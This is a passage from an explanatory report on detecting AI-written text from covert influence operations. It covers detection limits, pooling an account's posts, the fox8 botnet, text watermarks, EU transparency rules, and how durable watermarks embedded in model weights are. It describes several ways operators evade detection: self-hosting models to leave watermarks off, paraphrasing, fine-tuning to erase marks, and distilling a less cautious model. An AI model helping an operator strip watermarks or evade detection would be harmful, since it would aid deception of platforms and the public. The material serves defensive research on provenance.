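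If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Catching more than 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV above 0.89.

The theorem is correct, but Sadasivan and colleagues also concluded from it that detection will get harder as language models improve. That conclusion assumes that better models write more like people. Their evidence was that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text, at least when the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the patterns of groups.

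The prediction has not come true so far for ordinary assistants. In the 2026 tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents at a false positive rate of 0.01%, so TV for those documents must be at least about 0.97. The prediction fits base models and fine-tuned models better, and Sadasivan and colleagues mentioned an adversary who trains a model to mimic a particular group of people.

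The inequality also gives a minimum TV for text that somebody has detected. In the fine-tuning experiment, the hardest posts to detect came from the more heavily tuned GPT-4o. A classifier given samples from that model distinguished its posts from human ones with 71.6% accuracy. Half of the test posts were human, so the gap between the true and false positive rates was 2 × 0.716 − 1, or 0.43, and TV is at least that large. For the more heavily tuned Llama-3-8B, which an operator could host privately, the accuracy was 80.3%, so TV is at least 0.61.

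The fine-tuned posts still differed widely from human ones, and the main obstacle to detecting a private model's posts is lack of access to examples.

These TV values apply only to particular models and one collection of English tweets. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, because a lawyer, a teenager and a novelist all write differently. Text that is easy to distinguish from one group's writing may be much closer to another's.

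### What more posts add

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, answered the limit with the example of a Twitter account. An investigator who suspects that a bot runs the account can read hundreds of its posts. Each post carries a little evidence, and TV for the whole collection grows with the number of posts n. For large n, it is approximately:

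TV for n posts ≈ 1 − e^(−nC)

C, the Chernoff information, measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. Unless human and machine text are exactly alike, C is above zero and TV approaches 1 as more posts are pooled. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single post, so if that value halves, the investigator needs about four times as many posts.

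The two theorems are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit also applies to a collection of posts, but with the collection's larger TV.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a simple classifier on pairs of texts from the same source, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 for single texts to 0.97 for pairs. That gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves. Something else about the paired data may have helped, perhaps the reuse of the same texts in several pairs.

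The accuracy on fine-tuned posts gives a more modest example. Suppose a classifier is right about 71.6% of human posts and 71.6% of machine posts, and a platform takes a majority vote over 25 independent posts from one account. The vote is right if at least 13 of the 25 classifications are:

Σ (k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.716ᵏ × 0.284²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.99

(Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 25.)

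An account-level accuracy of 99% is still too low if few accounts belong to the operation. If 1% of accounts belong to it and no genuine user posts AI text, slightly more than half of the flagged accounts belong to genuine users. With 51 posts per account, the error rate falls to about 0.06%, and about 95% of the flagged accounts belong to the operation.

A lower threshold works better than a majority vote. The classifier that caught 27% of the heavily tuned Llama's posts had a false positive rate of 1%. If the posts are independent, flagging every account with at least four flagged posts out of 25 with this classifier would catch about 94% of the operation's accounts and wrongly flag about one human account in 9,000.

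Both examples need a classifier trained on samples from the operator's model. If a classifier with 50% accuracy is only guessing, a vote over any number of its classifications is also a guess. But some detectors have an accuracy near 50% because they use the wrong threshold, and their scores can still contain useful information. Dawkins and colleagues report that Binoculars, which needs no such samples, had an AUROC of 0.637 on the heavily tuned Llama-3-8B. If those scores follow bell curves, averaging them over 25 independent posts would raise the AUROC to about 0.96. On the heavily tuned GPT-4o, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.495, which is about chance, so averaging would not help.

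### When one person's posts share the same errors

All these calculations assume that a detector's errors on different posts are independent. That is unlikely for posts by one person, because the habits that make one post look machine-written will show up in the next.

Suppose the 1% false positive rate comes entirely from 2% of people, who write so formulaically that the detector flags half of their posts. The rule of four flags out of 25 posts would then flag nearly all of their accounts. The false positive rate for accounts would be about 2%, twice the rate for single posts, and about two thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

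Averaging more posts from one account helps only up to a point, because one person's posts tend to get similar scores. If those scores have a correlation of 0.2, an average of 25 posts is only as precise as an average of about four independent ones, and adding more posts can never make it more precise than an average of five. The platform can estimate this effect in advance by scoring many posts from each of a large number of known human accounts, including those of second-language writers. It then has to set its threshold using the account averages, which vary much more than they would if the posts were independent.

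The operation's posts can be related too, for example when one request produces ten variations on a tweet. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to related texts and found that the number of texts needed rises with the size of each related group and with how strongly the texts in it are related.

### A test on a real botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, tried account-level detection on real accounts. They had found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts, named it fox8, and observed that it mostly promoted cryptocurrency sites. The accounts revealed that they used ChatGPT by posting its refusal messages. Ordinary ChatGPT text should be easier to detect than text from a fine-tuned model, but detectors were also weaker in 2023.

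When each account's tweets were joined into one long text, OpenAI's detector gave most accounts scores near zero, probably because a string of unrelated tweets doesn't read like a document. Scoring each tweet separately and averaging the scores worked better. On a test set with equal numbers of bots and humans, the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84.

The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41%. When the 250 highest-scoring accounts were checked by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the false positives had only one or two very short tweets to average. The tweets "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, above the threshold of 52.7.

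Much of this problem was hard to see in the balanced test. The bots' average scores were centered on 57.7 with a standard deviation of 2.6, while the humans' were centered on 48.6 with a standard deviation of 9.7. If both followed bell curves, about a third of the human accounts scored above the threshold even in the balanced test, which would lead to an F1 score of 0.84.

The wide spread of the human averages is also consistent with personal style not averaging out, although some of these accounts may have had few tweets. A better detector would make fewer errors, but a platform would still need to test it on random accounts before using it.

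### Mixed accounts and accounts with few posts

Many accounts post both human and AI text. Wu and colleagues compared average AI scores between the first and second halves of each posting period for 44,936 LinkedIn authors. The average rose by at least 0.1 for 6,616 authors and fell by at least that much for 6,314. An influence operation may also mix the two, with people writing the important posts and a model writing the filler.

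Pooling is much less effective when an account mixes human and machine-written posts. If only a fifth of the posts are machine-written, the total variation distance (TV) between the account's posts and human ones is a fifth of what it would be if they all were. By Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, an investigator then needs about 25 times as many posts.

*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a way to test a source's texts one at a time as they arrive. It works like a gambler betting that the next detector score won't look human. If a person is writing, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large enough gain is evidence of a machine. The chance of wrongly flagging a human source stays below a chosen level, however long the test runs. One version handles accounts that mix human and machine text by testing whether every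 text is human-written. But many account owners now regularly ask a chatbot to polish announcements, so their accounts fail that test too, and even a perfect pooled detector would flag them along with the operation.

Pooling also requires the investigator to know which posts belong together. This is easy for a fake news site like CopyCop's, which may publish hundreds of articles under one name. It is much harder on a social network, where an operator can spread 10,000 posts over 5,000 accounts. Two posts per account are too few for averaging to help much, so the investigator first has to link the accounts through their behavior. Linking them because the detector gave their posts high scores would be circular, since any group of human posts chosen that way would also have a high average.

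## Why watermarks added during generation do not bind self-hosted models

The detectors described so far look for traces that a model leaves by accident. An AI company can also deliberately add a watermark to its model's output and later detect it with a secret key. For the company's own output, this works better than those detectors in some respects, mainly because the company knows the false positive rate in advance. But an operator who runs the model themselves can leave the watermark out.

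### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that many later ones build on. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a raw score called a *logit*. A standard formula (softmax) then turns the logits into probabilities. The watermarking software works between these two steps. For each new token, it does the following:

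1. It combines the preceding token, or the last few, with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. With those random numbers it splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. It adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It turns the logits into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

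The same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists from the finished text without the model or the prompt.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and δ is 2. The bonus multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.4. When the model has many good options and the green ones hold a quarter of the probability, the bonus raises their share to 71%. When the next word is nearly certain, the bonus has little effect. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" and is red, its chance drops only to about 97%. The watermark therefore accumulates where the wording can vary, and names and facts mostly stay the same.

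To check a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones, g, and computes:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unwatermarked text. With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones by chance. If it contains 90, z is 40 / 6.12, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unwatermarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 30,000.

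A post of 30 tokens with the same green share, 45%, has a z-score of only about 2.5. Roughly one human post in a hundred would score that high by chance, so a platform that flagged posts at that level would again get thousands of false alarms per million posts. At that green share, a text needs about 75 tokens to reach the threshold of 4.

Watermarks have an advantage over the detectors in the previous section, which repeatedly flag some people wrongly because of how they write. The green lists are random, so about a quarter of a person's tokens will be green whether that person is a novelist or is writing in a second language. The main exception is repetition, because someone who writes "Barack Obama" twenty times gets the same green or red result twenty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair of tokens only once. With that fix, pooling posts works about as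 well as the simple formulas predict, and three of the 30-token posts together have a z of about 4.4.

In a test with γ = 0.5 and passages of 200 tokens, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked text. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few likely next tokens, typically because it was reproducing memorized text.

### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is the best-known watermark in commercial use. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. The watermark key and the last few tokens determine which candidate wins each match, and the overall winner becomes the next token. When a run of preceding tokens repeats, the software picks the next token without the watermark (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*).

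The green-list scheme raises the probability of some words above what the model assigned. SynthID-Text distorts the output less because it changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The watermarked version chooses between them using the key and the preceding words instead of a random number. Google DeepMind compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers and found no significant difference.

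According to InfoQ (2026), Google uses SynthID in Gemini and has released code for the text version for Hugging Face's software, which people use to run downloaded models. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of the same method. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including older ones. For six of the older models, a customer may make the watermark unreliable by changing the temperature or other settings that control how the software picks words, even when the model runs on the company's own servers.

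Anthropic also acknowledges other limits. A short passage contains too few of Claude's word choices to detect the watermark, and the same may be true of a human text that Claude has only proofread. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark, but replacing every word removes it. If the watermark is found, Claude was probably involved, but it could have written the text or translated someone else's.

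A platform also can't check for a watermark itself, because it doesn't have the key. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Desyatirikov tried to determine from the outside whether Claude had a watermark. A published test for watermarks detected none in ten attempts on a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the result was formally inconclusive, partly because the model refused many of the requests.

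### Leaving the watermark off

The code that adds a watermark during generation is separate from the model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem using p, the model's probabilities for the next token. A watermarking service computes f(p, key), a modified version of those probabilities, and picks the token from that. Somebody who has the weights can pick the token directly from p, without applying the watermark.

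An operator who runs the model can avoid these watermarks without breaking or stealing anything. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced their scheme as one for "proprietary language models", and newer schemes of this kind have the same limitation. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) starts from the fact that people who run open models can easily switch such watermarks off. In software like the Hugging Face version of SynthID-Text, the watermark is off unless the person running the model turns it on, and an influence operator has no reason to do that.

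If a developer bundled watermarking software with the weights, the operator could delete the watermarking code or load the weights into a different program, such as Ollama, which appeared in CopyCop's script. Bundling might even make things worse, because the software would need the key to add the watermark, and anyone who downloaded it could extract the key and use it to plant the watermark in human writing.

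Leaving a watermark off is different from removing one later, although people often discuss both as ways to "evade" watermarks. Removal takes a lot of rewriting. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a simple version of the scheme, in which the software picks only green tokens and the green and red lists are the same size. Their attacker knows the key, alters 200 tokens out of 1,000, and makes the most damaging change every time. Each change can spoil at most two tokens, because it also changes the green list for the next token. At least 600 green tokens therefore remain, and z is still about 6.3.

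Paraphrasing weakens a watermark more, but it tends to leave fragments of the original wording. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the detector could still recognize watermarked text that people had thoroughly rewritten, given about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

The table shows the z that the formula predicts, with γ = 0.25. The green share of 30% for rewritten text is invented.

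| Length of text | Watermarked (45% green) | Watermarked, then rewritten (30% green) | Never watermarked (25% green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 200 tokens | 6.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1,200 tokens | 16 | 4.0 | 0 |

An investigator who suspects that an operation rewrites a commercial model's output can collect more of the operation's text and may eventually find the watermark. More text doesn't help if the operation hosts its own model. A million tokens from CopyCop's server, for example, would contain about as many green tokens (the ones a watermark favors) as a million tokens from a newspaper.

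### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, while very short text is exempt. They must also provide a way to detect the watermark, though they may limit access to verified experts while text watermarks remain less reliable than other kinds. Providers must make watermark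 detection interoperable by February 2, 2027.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published in July, also exclude short outputs and translations. Excluding translations is a problem for detecting foreign propaganda, which often needs translating. Anthropic says Claude's translations carry the watermark anyway.

Article 50(4) puts a separate duty on *deployers*, meaning those who use an AI system. If they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose that it is AI-generated. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

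These rules have visibly affected companies that want to do business in Europe. About 190 organizations have signed the Code, and 82 of them signed the part on marking, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Anthropic cites the law as its reason for watermarking Claude, and it applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region.

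Watermarks in ordinary AI text could indirectly help platforms find influence operations. In the earlier example of a million posts, a detector flagged 69,300 AI-written posts from ordinary users and 7,000 from the operation. If the platform could recognize a commercial watermark in 80% of those ordinary posts and set them aside, the operation's share of the remaining flags would rise from 8% to about 23%. The 80% figure is optimistic, since most posts are too short to carry a readable watermark and the platform would need access to every provider's detector. By setting watermarked posts aside, the platform would also miss those from any operator who still uses a commercial service.

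### Why the duties miss covert operators

On paper, the law could apply to CopyCop. It publishes machine-written political news on sites aimed at France, and the leftover model messages in its articles suggest that nobody properly reviewed them. The disclosure duty therefore seems clearly to apply to those sites. An operator who builds a text generator around a downloaded model might also count as the provider of an AI system, with a duty to watermark its output. Operating from outside the EU is no exemption either, as Reed Smith reports that the guidelines take a broad view of when content posted from abroad is "used in the EU".

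In practice, a regulator would have to find out who runs the sites, show that a machine wrote the articles, and then collect a fine from an operator in Moscow. The first two steps would already establish most of what a watermark could reveal. The disclosure duty has the same weakness, because an operation that hides who is behind it is unlikely to label its articles as AI-generated.

Laws elsewhere don't close this gap. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires large AI services to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio they generate, but not in text. China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, do cover text, but they encourage watermarks without requiring them. Services must generally add a visible label and put a hidden one in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the content. A visible label is easy to delete, and the metadata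 is lost when someone copies the words into a post.

Regulators could put the duty to watermark on the developers who release the weights, since they are much easier to find, but the EU mostly hasn't. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems but not open-source components that aren't complete systems, such as models. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard likewise reads the guidelines as excluding general-purpose models from Article 50 and only encouraging their providers to add marks. So a company that only publishes weights doesn't have to watermark anything, although one that offers a chatbot built on Llama has to watermark the chatbot's answers.

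The Code's first draft, in December 2025, went further and suggested that open-weight models have marks encoded in their weights during training, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reported. When this measure was at risk in the second draft, the human rights organization WITNESS warned in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) that without it, individual and informal use of open weights would carry no obligation "at any point in the chain".

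The final Code encourages but does not require model providers to implement watermarking "at the model level". In the Code, "model watermarking" means adding a watermark while the system generates text, not building one into the weights. A self-hosting operator could therefore leave the watermark off even if the developer had followed this advice fully.

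## Watermarks written into the weights

A developer can also change the weights before release so that the model's ordinary probabilities favor certain words. This *weight-embedded watermark* is present whatever software picks the tokens, and an operator has to alter the model or rewrite its text to remove it. Many people alter the models they download, so the watermark is only useful if it has *durability*, meaning it survives changes such as fine-tuning.

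### Training a model to favor green tokens

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that a model can learn the green-list watermark, in which a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which words get a bonus. They used two copies of Llama 2 7B. One copy, the teacher, ran with ordinary watermarking software. The researchers trained the other copy, the student, to produce the same next-token probabilities without that software, a procedure called distillation. The training minimizes the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

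gap = Σᵥ f(v) log (f(v) / q(v))

Here f(v) is the teacher's watermarked probability for token v, and q(v) is the student's probability for the same token. The gap is zero only if the two match. In a second version, the student trained on 640,000 passages that the watermarked teacher generated.

Students learned simple rules much better than complicated ones. The student's 200-token passages had a median p-value (the chance that unwatermarked text would score as high) of 7 in a billion when the green list depended on one preceding token, but 1 in 10 when it depended on two. A list that never changes is the easiest to learn, but it is also easier for outsiders to work out, because the model always favors the same words.

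The learned watermark reduced the text's fluency about as much as the watermarking software did. The text's perplexity under a larger model rose from 11.8 to 17.6. But an operator couldn't remove the watermark by changing the settings that control word choice. Settings that stick to the most probable tokens even made it easier to detect.

Distillation also lets outsiders copy a watermark. Gu and colleagues took a Llama chat model that refused every harmful request in their test and trained a less cautious model on its watermarked answers. The second model complied with 71% of those requests, and the watermark test gave its harmful answers a median p-value of 0.002. The researchers concluded that nobody should use a watermark to blame a particular model for a text.

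### Secret noise in the weights

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to watermark a model without further training. In some models, the last step adds a constant, called a bias, to each token's logit. The method adds a random number Δ(v) to the bias of every token v, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. These numbers are the secret key. Tokens with a positive Δ(v) then appear slightly more often than they otherwise would.

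The detector adds up the secret numbers of the *distinct* tokens in a text, counting each token once however often it appears. If S is the set of distinct tokens and |S| is their number, it flags the text when the sum is at least |S|ε²τ, where τ is a chosen constant. In unwatermarked text the sum has a standard deviation of ε√|S|, so the same test can be written as a z-score:

z = Σ Δ(v) / (ε√|S|), summed over the tokens v in S

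Suppose ε is 0.6 and a text has 100 distinct tokens whose secret numbers average 0.2. The sum is 20, the standard deviation is 6, and z is 3.3. A post with 25 distinct tokens and the same average has a z of only 1.7, which about one human post in 20 would reach by chance.

Gloaguen and colleagues, who later tested this watermark, print a different formula. It counts a repeated token each time it appears and divides by ε times the length of the text, rather than ε times the square root of the length. This can't be the z-test behind their results. The watermark raises the average secret number by at most roughly ε², which is 0.36 at their setting of ε = 0.6, so the formula would give watermarked text a score of at most about 0.6. The threshold for a z-test with a 5% false positive rate is 1.64, yet they report detecting 98% of watermarked texts. They presumably used a correct version or set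 the threshold from data.

Christ and colleagues call their watermark "unremovable", and they prove that removing it must damage the model. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't know the original biases and changes only the biases. Their strongest attack added more random noise, and by the time it had cut the detection rate to 50%, the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

An operator could much more easily delete the output bias that carries the watermark. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenMarkX* that the standard software for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models has no output bias. A developer would have to add one, and deleting it would restore the original model.

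GaussMark avoids this problem by putting the noise into weights that the model needs. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a small random number to every weight in part of one layer, and these numbers, ξ, are the key. To test a text, the detector computes the gradient g of the text's log-probability, which shows how to change those weights to make the text more probable. It then measures how well that direction agrees with the secret noise:

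ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ|g|)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the marked model wrote the text, the noise helped make that text probable, so ψ tends to be positive. If the text is independent of the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution whoever wrote it, because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. A platform would therefore know the false positive rate in advance, even for second-language writers.

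That guarantee requires the detector to run the model on every text and the developer to find a suitable layer and noise level for each model. The signal is also fairly weak, although *MarkTune* (2025) describes extra fine-tuning that strengthens it without a matching loss of text quality.

### OpenStamp and its likelihood-ratio test

OpenStamp, which Bakshi and colleagues published in August 2026, changes the final layer of the model. This layer is a matrix that turns the model's internal state into logits, and OpenStamp adds a second matrix to it:

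ΔW = G S P

P maps the internal state to a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together. S uses the position in that space to select a blend of 254 fixed green lists, and G adds a bonus to the tokens on those lists. The watermark therefore tends to favor the same words in two sentences that mean the same thing, which helps it survive paraphrasing.

The detector compares how probable each token is under the marked model and under the unmarked original, then averages over the T tokens of the text:

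LLR = (1/T) Σ log (p_marked(wᵢ) / p_original(wᵢ))

A token with a probability of 0.12 in the marked model and 0.10 in the original adds 0.18 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.09 in the marked model and 0.10 in the original subtracts 0.11. Text from the marked model contains more of the favored tokens, so its average is higher, and the detector can calculate that average without the prompt.

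This log-likelihood ratio (LLR) explains part of OpenStamp's lead over earlier watermarks. When Bakshi and colleagues used it to detect the other watermarks in Llama-2-7B text, GaussMark's detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 74% to 92%, and the rates for the distilled green list and the bias noise rose from about 97% to 100%.

The better detector has no guaranteed false positive rate on human text, because human texts differ in how they score. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) gives a bound for text written by the unmarked original model: the total score exceeds a threshold τ with probability at most e^−τ. This bound doesn't cover human writing, and platforms mostly worry about wrongly flagging people. A platform would therefore have to set the threshold from human posts, as it does for ordinary statistical detectors.

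OpenStamp's design helps most against paraphrasing. Bakshi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrite watermarked Llama-2-7B passages and measured detection at a false positive rate of 1%. OpenStamp's detector caught 91% of the rewrites, compared with 72% for the bias noise, 60% for the distilled green list and 55% for GaussMark. Without the step that groups similar meanings, OpenStamp caught 76%. The full version caught 79% on Mistral-7B. Most texts of this length would therefore remain detectable if an operator only added a paraphrasing step.

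OpenStamp also requires that the original weights have never been public, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. In practice the other designs have the same requirement, since an operator who can download the unmarked original has no reason to use the marked copy.

### What survives changes to the model

Gloaguen and colleagues put watermarks into Llama-2-7B, altered the model in various ways and had each altered version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of passages in which the watermark was detected, at a false positive rate of 5%. *Quantization* stores the weights with less precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero. *Merging* blends the weights of two models, here the watermarked model and the original. *LoRA* is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute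 because it trains only a small add-on to the weights.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Bias noise | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4) | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 100% | not tested | 97% |
| Equal merge with the original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 94% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
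| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

With 100 passages per cell, differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Quantization and pruning hardly affect these watermarks, because both are designed to preserve the model's behavior. Fine-tuning on ordinary text, by contrast, teaches the model to imitate writing that has no watermark.

Shekhar and colleagues express this difference mathematically for OpenStamp. Let d(v) be the watermark's bonus for token v and r(v) the amount by which a later modification changes that token's logit. The expected evidence per token then changes by approximately:

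Cov(d, r)

This is the covariance of the two, weighted by the marked model's probabilities. A modification that systematically lowers favored tokens removes the evidence, while one that raises some and lowers others leaves it roughly intact. The formula closely matched the average loss of evidence they measured after LoRA fine-tuning.

Xue and colleagues found the same thing when they fine-tuned a watermarked Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary text destroyed the watermark, while fine-tuning on watermarked text preserved it.

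Detection also depends on the kind of text used to test the altered model. After fine-tuning on math problems, the watermarks in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment remained fairly detectable in news-style text but not in answers to math questions. Bakshi and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained watermarked Llama-2-7B models to follow instructions. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

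| Watermark | News text after instruction tuning | Answers to instructions after the same tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Bias noise | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

An influence operator fine-tunes a model for the kind of text the operation will publish. If that is partisan tweets, the detection rate on partisan tweets is the only one that matters, and it is probably the one that drops most. (OpenStamp lost ground here even though the tuning left the final layer, which carries its watermark, untouched. On Mistral-7B it fell to 45%.)

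When Bakshi and colleagues continued to fine-tune on web text for up to 2,500 steps, OpenStamp's detection rate kept falling, though it stayed above those of the other watermarks. Shekhar and colleagues tested it on outputs of only 64 tokens. These are closer in length to a social media post, so the results better indicate what a platform could expect. The detector still caught between 86% and 95% of these outputs after quantization or pruning. After 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text, it caught 29% of those from Llama-2-7B and 12% of those from Mistral-7B. Shekhar and colleagues also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the share of texts the detector would miss, but the limit was 100% in every case they tested.

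Newer training methods slow the decline. Xue and colleagues train the model and the watermark's rule together so that the model can learn the rule. They also train against changes that would erase the watermark. At a false positive rate of 5%, their detector caught 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500. The rates for the best earlier methods were 48% and 23%. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes training that simulates merges and makes watermarks more likely to survive real ones.

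Training on more watermarked text also helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into a small GPT-2 model using 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at 1% false positives was 63%, compared with 47% for the usual amount. The benefit leveled off in further experiments, and training a large model this way would be expensive.

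### What the tests leave out

The tests of full fine-tuning may exaggerate how much an ordinary operator's tuning would damage a watermark. In Gloaguen and colleagues' setup, 500 steps on web text cover about 8 million tokens. Dawkins and colleagues tuned for style on at most 2,000 tweets, which is fewer than 100,000 tokens. Even several passes over those tweets would cover far fewer tokens than the 500 steps do. But such tuning targets the kind of text the operator wants, where watermarks are weakest. Testing a watermarked model tuned on tweets would settle this and take little compute.

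These detection rates are also for single passages, while a fake news site may publish hundreds of articles. If the scores follow bell curves, a detection rate of 35% at 5% false positives implies an average z-score of about 1.3 for watermarked passages. Ten independent passages together would have a z-score of about 4, enough to flag the site. At the 22% rate after 2,500 steps, reaching that score would take about 21 passages. So "not durable" is a fair description of the watermark in a single text, but a weakened watermark could still expose a site like CopyCop's.

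Pooling articles works less well for the bias noise, because each token's secret number is the same in every article and additional articles mostly repeat tokens that the detector has already counted.

If an operator downloads an uncensored model, as CopyCop probably did, a watermark in the original model would have to survive the uncensoring. The results above suggest that uncensoring by fine-tuning would weaken it. The durability tests did not include abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. Abliteration may do less damage to the watermark because it doesn't target word choice in general.

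### Limits that better algorithms can't remove

Even a perfectly durable watermark in new models would not mark text from models that people have already downloaded. The Llama variants that CopyCop is thought to use are public, as are the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models that the Chinese police teams reported trying. An operator can keep using these old models for years, because rewriting news articles doesn't require the latest model.

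Bakshi and colleagues published marked copies of four popular open models to encourage developers. The unmarked versions of such models are already available, so the copies can demonstrate the method but can't constrain anyone.

Watermarking also depends on developers agreeing to mark their models, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require them to do it in the weights. Even if most did, an operator who wanted to avoid detection would need only one good model without a watermark. Watermarks would then mainly identify text from operators who didn't know about them or didn't care.

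Bakshi and colleagues propose that the developer keep the original weights and run the detector as an online service. A platform would then have to send suspicious posts to every developer whose model might have generated them. To detect posts from the Chinese police teams, it would have to ask Chinese companies to help expose a Chinese government operation.

Checking many watermarks also produces more false alarms. If a platform tested each post against 20 developers' watermarks, each with an independent false positive rate of 1%, about 18% of human posts would trigger at least one. The platform would need much stricter thresholds, which short watermarked posts would rarely meet.

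Publishing the keys would let investigators check for the watermark without relying on developers, but it would also show operators which words to avoid. An open detection service carries some of the same risk, because an operator could keep submitting altered text until the watermark was no longer detected. Developers therefore have good reason to give access only to investigators they trust, as Anthropic does for Claude's watermark.

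### The case for marking models anyway

Unlike a generation-time watermark, one embedded in the weights stays in place if the operator does nothing. Many operators won't bother to remove it. An operator as careless as CopyCop's is unlikely to fine-tune a model on millions of tokens to remove a signal that no reader can see.

These watermarks survive quantization, a common change to downloaded models. Gu and colleagues suggested marking chat models, since users are unlikely to fine-tune them further. That seems too optimistic given how many people want uncensored versions, but plenty of users do run chat models unmodified.

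A watermark may not add much for unmodified chat models, though, because Pangram caught nearly all of their ordinary output in its developers' tests. It would be more valuable for base models, whose text often passes as human. Gloaguen and colleagues and Bakshi and colleagues used base models in their main tests, and their watermark detectors caught nearly all the unaltered output. Watermarking base models before release could help catch text that trained classifiers have struggled to detect, at least when operators use the models as downloaded.

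Watermarking appears to reduce a model's quality only modestly. OpenStamp didn't measurably reduce Llama-2-7B's accuracy on three standard benchmarks, although it raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B's text from 13.1 to 15.9. The OpenStamp paper also tests the obvious attack of wiping the final layer and training a new one. After 800 million tokens of training, the repaired model's perplexity was 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model, which would leave an operator with nearly unusable text. Fine-tuning remains an easier way to remove the watermark, and developers can't prevent it without giving up open weights.

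## How platforms detect coordinated accounts, and how language models change the task

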